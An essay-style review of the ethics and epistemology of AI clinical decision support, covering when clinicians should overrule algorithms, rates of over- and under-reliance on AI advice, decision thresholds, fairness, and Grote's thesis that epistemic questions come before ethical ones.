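### Overruling it, or asking another doctor

A doctor may know things that are not in the algorithm's data, and she is the one who has to answer to the patient. Both are good reasons to give her the last word. The European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output. In the interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, several cardiologists and patients also wanted professionals to check AI results and overrule them when necessary.

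As Pozzi and colleagues point out, such provisions leave open when overruling is appropriate. Doctors must still decide in each case, and they can decide badly. In the ear study, clinicians who rejected the algorithm's diagnosis were wrong about two-thirds of the time.

In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose a more definite rule, which they call the "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes her diagnosis first. If the algorithm's output confirms it, she may proceed, and if the two conflict, another physician breaks the tie. Most patients would benefit from a fast check, while the difficult cases would go to two people who can exchange reasons and share responsibility. The rule is close to what doctors say they would do. In *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists who were asked about AI recommendations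 that contradicted their judgment most often said they would order further investigations, and many said they would consult a colleague.

The rule could be expensive, because in the ear study it would have required another physician for 38% of assessments. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* adds that such a review may introduce its own subjectivity.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too. A doctor and an algorithm may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. In the table, agreement on x raises the probability of x from 80% to 95% at hospital A but leaves it at 80% at hospital B. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule would have to cover agreements too, and so would save no time.

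That inference goes too far, because at both hospitals the doctor is wrong in 20 of the 40 disagreements but in only 20 of the 160 agreements. A hospital short of specialists will catch more errors per consultation by sending them the disagreements rather than the agreements, even though agreement doesn't prove that the doctor is right.

Kempt and Nagel also worry that doctors will look at the algorithm's diagnosis first and then construct their own to fit. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, tested whether the order matters. Clinicians who used AI as a first opinion scored 85% on diagnostic cases, those who used it as a second opinion scored 82%, and those with only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant overall, but the first-opinion group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial therefore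 does not support the idea that clinicians decide better if they reach their own diagnosis first, although a good average score does not rule out the copying that Kempt and Nagel fear.

### Disagreement as information

Pozzi and colleagues reject the assumption that either the clinician or the algorithm must prevail. In their example, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. An imaginary system, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. The physician, Dr. Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs. She has seen that the patient is stable and has heard the patient's worries about bleeding, while PE-TER compares the patient's data with those of similar patients. After considering the recommendation, Dr. Parker might choose a short course of anticoagulants,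 which neither had proposed.

Pozzi and colleagues want clinicians to ask what a disagreement is about. The clinician and the algorithm may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or reflect different values. For example, full-dose treatment and close monitoring are both cautious choices, but the first guards against clots and the second against bleeding. Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response, so Pozzi and colleagues oppose any standard protocol.

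Pozzi and colleagues also reject calling algorithms epistemic authorities. They adopt the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, on which an authority's opinion is a reason to disregard the other evidence one has. An algorithm's output rarely deserves that status, because a clinician has to weigh it against everything else she knows about the patient. This view is close to Grote and Berens's idea of algorithmic evidence.

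The editorial *Computer Says*, by Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, develops the idea. It suggests that clinicians treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty rather than error, and reassess the assumptions on both sides.

This advice is good but incomplete. The arithmetic above supports it, since a case really is uncertain when two calibrated judges with independent evidence disagree with 0.8 confidence each. But the advice works better for Dr. Parker than for the dermatologist of 2020, because a dose can be halved, while no diagnosis lies midway between two unrelated skin diseases. Pozzi and colleagues also object that a second opinion may delay urgent treatment for a clot, but several of their own suggestions, such as suspending judgment, gathering more evidence and repeating the diagnostic process, take time as well. The advice also leaves the original question open, because a clinician who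 agrees that the output is evidence still has to decide how much it should count.

### How clinicians respond in practice

In *How competitors become collaborators*, Grote and Berens (2022) identify four factors that may lead clinicians to rely too much on algorithms: false expectations, miscalibrated uncertainties, a lack of explanations, and the social and technical setting in which the algorithms are used. They also argue that successful collaboration depends on the clinician adjusting, even though the algorithm is meant to assist the clinician.

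In the 2021 essay, Grote said that explanations should help doctors working with an algorithm diagnose better than either the doctors or the algorithm alone. Few tools may meet this demanding standard. In *From Tool to Teammate*, AI clearly helped the clinicians, but the AI alone scored 87%, slightly above both groups that used it, though the difference was not significant.

Clinicians can follow bad advice or ignore good advice, and an average score can hide both mistakes. Researchers therefore measure how often clinicians who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often clinicians who were right resist incorrect advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both rates for 46 physicians, who answered questions first without help and then with a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. *Psychological Factors Influencing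 Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a web-based experiment with dermatologists, found only a very small gain.

| | Switched to correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with a language model, all answers | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| Same study, advice without a citation | 34% | 92% |
| Same study, advice with a citation | 77% | 35% |
| Dermatologists | 10.0% | 85.6% |

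The dermatologists relied too little on advice. They took correct advice in 139 of 1,384 cases in which it would have helped, and gave up a correct answer in 82 of 569 cases in which the advice was wrong. Ammeling and colleagues describe a general tendency to give advice too little weight compared with one's own beliefs, known as egocentric discounting. Overreliance is a real danger, but a hospital cannot assume that its clinicians are prone to it.

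Grote and Berens complain that an algorithm gives no reasons. Language models can supply reasons and references, but physicians were more willing to accept advice when it came with citations, whether the advice was right or wrong. If the citations caused this difference, they would add more correct answers than they removed only where the advice is right in more than about 57% of the disagreements in which either the physician or the model is right.

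Reporting uncertainty, as Grote proposes, should make clinicians more careful when the system is unsure, and that care should lead to better decisions. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested both effects in breast cancer diagnosis, using an AI that was about 80% accurate. When the system showed low confidence, participants agreed with it less and took longer, but their diagnostic performance did not change significantly. When it showed high confidence, their performance fell slightly, perhaps because they relied on it too much.

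*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a study in which five medical experts saw images of blood cells, each with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, three with high uncertainty and three with low. The experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. Five people are too few to establish a rate, but the result suggests that showing an uncertainty score may not be enough to prevent overreliance.

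A clinician also has to judge her own reliability. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analysed data on radiologists who worked with and without AI. Among radiologists with similar unassisted accuracy, those whose confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more from the AI. This fits the claim that collaboration requires clinicians to adjust and algorithms to improve. But this is a correlation, so it does not establish that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help them use AI better.

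## Whether questions of knowledge come before questions of ethics

A clinician who cannot tell how far to trust a model's output also has an ethical problem, because she is responsible for what she does with it. In their 2020 paper, Grote and Berens traced several ethical problems of medical AI largely to this uncertainty. In 2024 Grote, writing alone, argued that ethicists will make the most progress on such problems by starting with epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The 2020 paper doesn't make this claim.

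### From uncertainty to ethical problems

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they choose what protects them from blame over what is best for the patient. For the dermatologist in the 2020 example, deferring to the algorithm is safer even when her own diagnosis is better. If she defers and the patient comes to harm, she can say that she followed an accurate system, whereas if she keeps to her own diagnosis and is wrong, others may accuse her of ignoring evidence. Grote and Berens add that a doctor who is short of time may start to interpret the rest of the evidence as confirming the algorithm's output.

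A doctor who doesn't know how certain a diagnosis is, or what a recommendation is based on, cannot tell the patient. Grote and Berens fear that informed consent could then become a legal formality. They also largely accept the ethicist Rosalind McDougall's argument that ranking treatments by how long patients live imposes that aim on a patient who would rather suffer less. This problem comes from a choice of values, so even a perfectly accurate system could have it.

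Accountability becomes unclear when several parties contribute to an error. IBM's Watson gave many wrong recommendations for cancer patients because its developers had trained it mostly on a small number of invented cases. If a doctor follows such a recommendation under pressure from her hospital, she, the hospital and IBM all contribute to the mistake, and none is fully to blame.

The risk of error may also fall unfairly on some groups. A system can be accurate overall but worse at detecting disease in patients with darker skin, because its training data included too few of them. Grote and Berens propose testing the system separately in each group. They add that justice may require compensation for the disadvantaged groups, such as a mandatory second opinion. Testing would show how well the system works for each group, but the case for compensation depends on a view about equality.

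### Grote's thesis

In *Machine learning in healthcare and the methodological priority of epistemology over ethics* (2024), Grote describes machine-learning models as "cognitive interventions" that support the decisions of physicians and patients. Models can be unreliable and opaque, and some people know much more about them than others. Physicians and patients therefore face problems of inference, because they don't know what they may conclude from an output. Grote holds that these problems "lay the grounds for many ethical problems". He argues that the best remedy is to isolate the epistemic core of each ethical problem and find norms for it. Such a norm might specify how strongly a doctor should believe a diagnosis given certain evidence.

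He applies the method to trust, responsibility, paternalism and fairness. Whether doctors should trust a model becomes a question of what evidence they need about its reliability, which was also the subject of his 2021 commentary. For paternalism, the central question about knowledge is what a patient must know about a recommendation to make her own choice. For fairness, the questions are how reliable the output is for different groups of patients, and whether the model predicts what its users think it predicts.

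Responsibility is the best example of how the method works. *Shaking up the dogma* (Grote and Buchholz 2025) summarises Grote's proposal that hospitals should protect clinicians' epistemic authority with suitable norms, instead of worrying about how AI spreads responsibility for diagnostic errors. These norms would cover how to combine human and machine judgment, and how to resolve disagreements when one side lacks information.

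Imagine that a dermatologist considers a mole harmless, the algorithm's output is melanoma, and she sends the patient home. The patient has melanoma. Without agreed rules, the hospital can blame her for ignoring the output, she can blame the company for selling an opaque system, and the company can blame the hospital for using it on unsuitable patients. But suppose that the three had agreed on the following beforehand:

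- The company reports error rates for each skin type.
- The hospital records how earlier disagreements between its doctors and the algorithm turned out.
- The doctor takes a biopsy if at least 5% of similar disagreements proved to be melanoma.

If the record showed 12% and the dermatologist took no biopsy, she is responsible. If the hospital never compiled a record, much of the responsibility shifts to the hospital. If the company hid a high error rate for this patient's skin type, much of it shifts to the company. The rules make blame easier to assign because they establish what each party had to find out. They would also prevent some of the errors, an advantage over a theory that only assigns blame afterwards.

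However, the rules don't settle every ethical question. If the record showed 3%, everyone may have followed the rules and still missed the patient's melanoma, and someone has to decide whether she deserves compensation. Someone also had to choose the 5% threshold, which no amount of data about moles can determine.

Babushkina defends a related view in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, shifting the focus from whom to blame after an action to how a person can prevent harm while deciding. In the main example, you must decide whether to adopt an animal you cannot see, and you rely on a program that classifies it as probably a dog. The program has a high success rate, but only because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. On this view, acting responsibly requires you to examine your reasons for believing the output before you take the animal home. Babushkina also wants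 to show that moral norms for AI depend on epistemic ones, a stronger claim than saying where ethicists should begin.

### What "priority" means

"Priority" could mean that epistemic problems cause ethical ones, that ethicists should deal with epistemic problems first, or that epistemic problems matter more. Grote's paper supports the causal claim for many problems, though not for all. It most directly supports the claim that ethicists should deal with epistemic problems first, which is the thesis in its title. It does not support the claim that epistemic problems matter more, because Grote wants to solve them in order to remedy ethical ones.

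The causal claim doesn't establish the claim about order. A hospital could solve part of the accountability problem by paying injured patients from a fund that requires no proof of fault, without anyone learning more about the algorithm. Grote's thesis therefore also depends on the premise that better inference is usually the most effective remedy. The premise is plausible for errors that better rules would prevent, but less plausible for McDougall's patient, whose doctor may fully understand the ranking.

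### Can ethics change what a doctor should believe?

Pozzi and Durán (2024), in *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, object to what they call the "informativeness account", in which epistemology influences ethics but not the reverse. On this account, facts about a model's reliability or opacity help to identify ethical problems, but ethical considerations never change the assessment of what someone is justified in believing. Their main target is a 2016 survey of the ethics of algorithms by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues. They cite the 2020 paper by Grote and Berens as an example of work that connects epistemic problems to ethical ones, but don't discuss Grote's later thesis.

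Pozzi and Durán imagine a system called med+ML that classifies a patient's mole as melanoma and recommends chemotherapy. The diagnosis is reliable and the explanation is good. But chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which may require a blood transfusion, and the patient's values rule out transfusions. Pozzi and Durán say that the physician is still justified in believing that chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically, but not that it is the best treatment for this patient overall. They conclude that the patient's values should regulate the epistemic assessment, and that the system should take those values into account and produce a new recommendation, perhaps for surgery, with a new explanation.

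If it cannot, they argue, the patient suffers epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone in her capacity as a knower. The concept comes from Miranda Fricker (not the Elizabeth Fricker whose conditions for testimony Grote and Berens use). The system processes the patient's test results, but nothing she says can alter its output, so each time she refuses chemotherapy it returns the same recommendation. The patient becomes a mere source of information instead of an informant who contributes knowledge, which Fricker calls epistemic objectification.

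American systems that predict which patients will misuse opioids are a real case behind the worry, and Pozzi (2023) criticised them in *Automated opioid risk scores*. Doctors cannot see how these systems classify a patient as high-risk, yet Pozzi and Durán report that the scores have in effect replaced medical judgment and led doctors to abandon patients or deny them medication.

A defender of Grote can explain part of the melanoma case without giving ethics a role in the assessment, because the patient's refusal of transfusions also affects what will happen. Suppose chemotherapy gives a 70% chance of survival if doctors can use transfusions and 50% if they cannot, while surgery gives 60%. Surgery is then the better choice for this patient even if survival is all that matters. A system that ignores her refusal leaves out relevant evidence, which is an epistemic mistake.

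This reply doesn't cover the whole case. If chemotherapy without transfusions still gave a 65% chance of survival, the patient might prefer surgery for other reasons, and medical evidence could not show how much an extra 5% should count. The patient's values determine whether the physician should look for the treatment with the best chance of survival or for something else. Without knowing which, the physician cannot judge whether an explanation of why chemotherapy is "best" is a good one. This is the most convincing part of Pozzi and Durán's argument.

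Their charge of injustice applies to fewer cases, because it depends on the doctor being unable to contest the recommendation or intervene on the patient's behalf. Styger, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in a volume that Durán and Pozzi edited, argue that machine learning does not displace human epistemic agents. In many clinics, a doctor could ask about transfusions and set the output aside. The charge is strong against systems that doctors cannot overrule in practice, such as the opioid scores, but it doesn't apply to every approach that starts with epistemology.

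### Treating the two as equals

Russo, Schliesser and Wagemans (2024), in *Connecting ethics and epistemology of AI*, reject the division more generally. They call their framework "epistemology-cum-ethics" because they consider both fields equally important. They base trust on the process that produces an output, while others focus on the output itself. They want both experts and non-experts to be able to assess that process, and they want designers to consider values explicitly at every stage, from the first design to use and assessment. For a retinal screening system, this could mean asking patients which errors they fear most before anyone collects the training images.

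Russo and colleagues' framework shares some foundations with the reliabilist views discussed earlier. In a draft, they built on Durán and Jongsma's computational reliabilism and added ways to question the authority of expert opinion.

Grote's thesis concerns the order of work, so it is compatible with the view that questions of knowledge and ethics are equally important. It conflicts with the demand to consider values at every stage. If designers have to do that, ethicists cannot wait until the epistemic problems are solved.

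### Choosing a threshold

The 5% in the biopsy rule is an example of what philosophers call inductive risk. How much evidence we need before accepting a hypothesis depends partly on how bad it would be to accept or reject it wrongly. Grote and Buchholz report that the philosopher Koray Karaca applies this argument to a model that detects cancer and concludes that its developers must make social value judgments.

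Let *p* be a calibrated probability of disease. Referring the patient is better than sending her home if *p* times the harm of a missed case exceeds (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false alarm. The threshold is therefore

threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a missed case)

The threshold is 0.1 if missing a case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. The table applies both thresholds to the same imaginary model and 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease.

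| Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 150 |

The lower threshold finds 25 more cases and causes 130 more false alarms, or 5.2 for each extra case. It is better only if a missed case is more than 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Researchers can measure the numbers in the table, and nobody could choose sensibly without them. But even knowing them perfectly wouldn't determine how bad a missed case is.

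Developers can leave part of this judgment to others by reporting the probability of disease. A patient who fears a biopsy could then use a higher threshold than one who fears cancer, which is a good reason to prefer a calibrated probability to only a label of "diseased" or "healthy". This approach works less well for a screening programme that refers thousands of people automatically, because someone has to set its threshold in advance.

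A threshold can also affect groups differently. In *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, Grote and Keeling imagine a hospital that sends patients to intensive care once their risk score reaches a certain level. Women with that score are, on average, more critically ill than men with the same score. Recalibrating the scores is epistemic work and would help, but the hospital must first decide which groups to compare. Grote and Keeling observe that lower accuracy for golf players would be a flaw in a model but not necessarily a moral wrong, since playing golf doesn't matter morally in the way race or gender does. They argue that equalising accuracy between groups is not enough for fairness.

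### Values in the training labels

Reporting probabilities doesn't remove the values that enter through the labels. Grote and Berens discussed this in 2020 as "normative alignment", the process by which an algorithm changes a hospital's standards of evidence and diagnosis. They described three ways this happens. Clinicians who defer to the algorithm let its outputs determine treatment. Clinicians must also adopt the concepts behind those outputs to interpret them. And developers need a common standard for labelling their data, and that standard fixes what counts as a disease.

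The last point relates to an old dispute in the philosophy of medicine. Naturalists such as Christopher Boorse define disease as biological dysfunction, without reference to values. Normativists think the concept contains value judgments, for example about who should receive treatment. Grote and Berens side with the normativists, at least for medical practice. Hospitals and countries may define a mental illness differently, so a hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere may adopt another institution's definition. Its clinicians may not notice, because the model's output doesn't include the definition.

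Calibration doesn't settle which definition of an illness to use. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a score of 0.8 have depression under the definition used for the training labels, but only 60 do under the stricter definition used by the hospital that bought the model. The model is then calibrated under the first definition and overconfident under the second. The hospital could find the difference of 20 patients by checking the model locally, but it would still have to decide whether those 20 should count as ill.

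A model can predict its label perfectly and still lead to unfair treatment. Grote and Keeling discuss an algorithm, widely used in the United States, that relied on patients' health costs to estimate how much care they needed. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Black patients had less access to healthcare, so their costs understated their needs. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed the problem. The discovery that cost was a poor measure of need was epistemic, but it counted as a discovery of unfairness only because people thought care should depend on need.

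### Whether the method survives

Grote and Buchholz come closest to replying to these objections. They mostly agree with Russo and colleagues, and say they don't consider machine-learning models value-neutral. They defend the priority of epistemic questions more narrowly, by trying to show that particular conflicts that seem to require moral judgment have epistemic solutions.

Their main example is the choice between an accurate model that nobody can understand and a less accurate one that people can. They hold that a real trade-off exists only if we cannot have both goods and neither option is clearly better. Developers can sometimes achieve both. Grote and Buchholz cite a network for mammograms that compares parts of an image with learned examples, so doctors can follow how it reaches its results, and it is nearly as accurate as the best models. In other cases, the model's purpose determines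 which option is better. Scientists who want to predict the structure of proteins should choose the most accurate model, since prediction is what they need for now.

Neither solution settles where to set the threshold. A better model may reduce both missed cases and false alarms, but unless it separates sick and healthy patients perfectly, someone still has to weigh one error against the other. Neither error is clearly preferable without a judgment about harm. Grote and Buchholz accept that sometimes "there may be no epistemic solution available". In such cases, their method would show where moral values are needed.

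Grote and Berens's own procedure also weakens the claim that questions of knowledge strictly come before questions of ethics. People following it specify the epistemic and moral values behind a conflict before they consider which model would resolve it, and its solutions require a well-specified purpose. In medicine, specifying the purpose means deciding what counts as disease and which outcomes matter to patients, and someone has to make those decisions before anyone can measure a model's reliability.

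Grote's thesis is therefore sound advice on where to look for remedies once the purpose is clear, as it is in many problems of trust and responsibility. But epistemology need not always come first. The hospital with two definitions of depression needs an ethical judgment to decide what the model should detect, and then a calibration check. If the check shows that the model misses the patients who most need help, the hospital may then need another ethical judgment.
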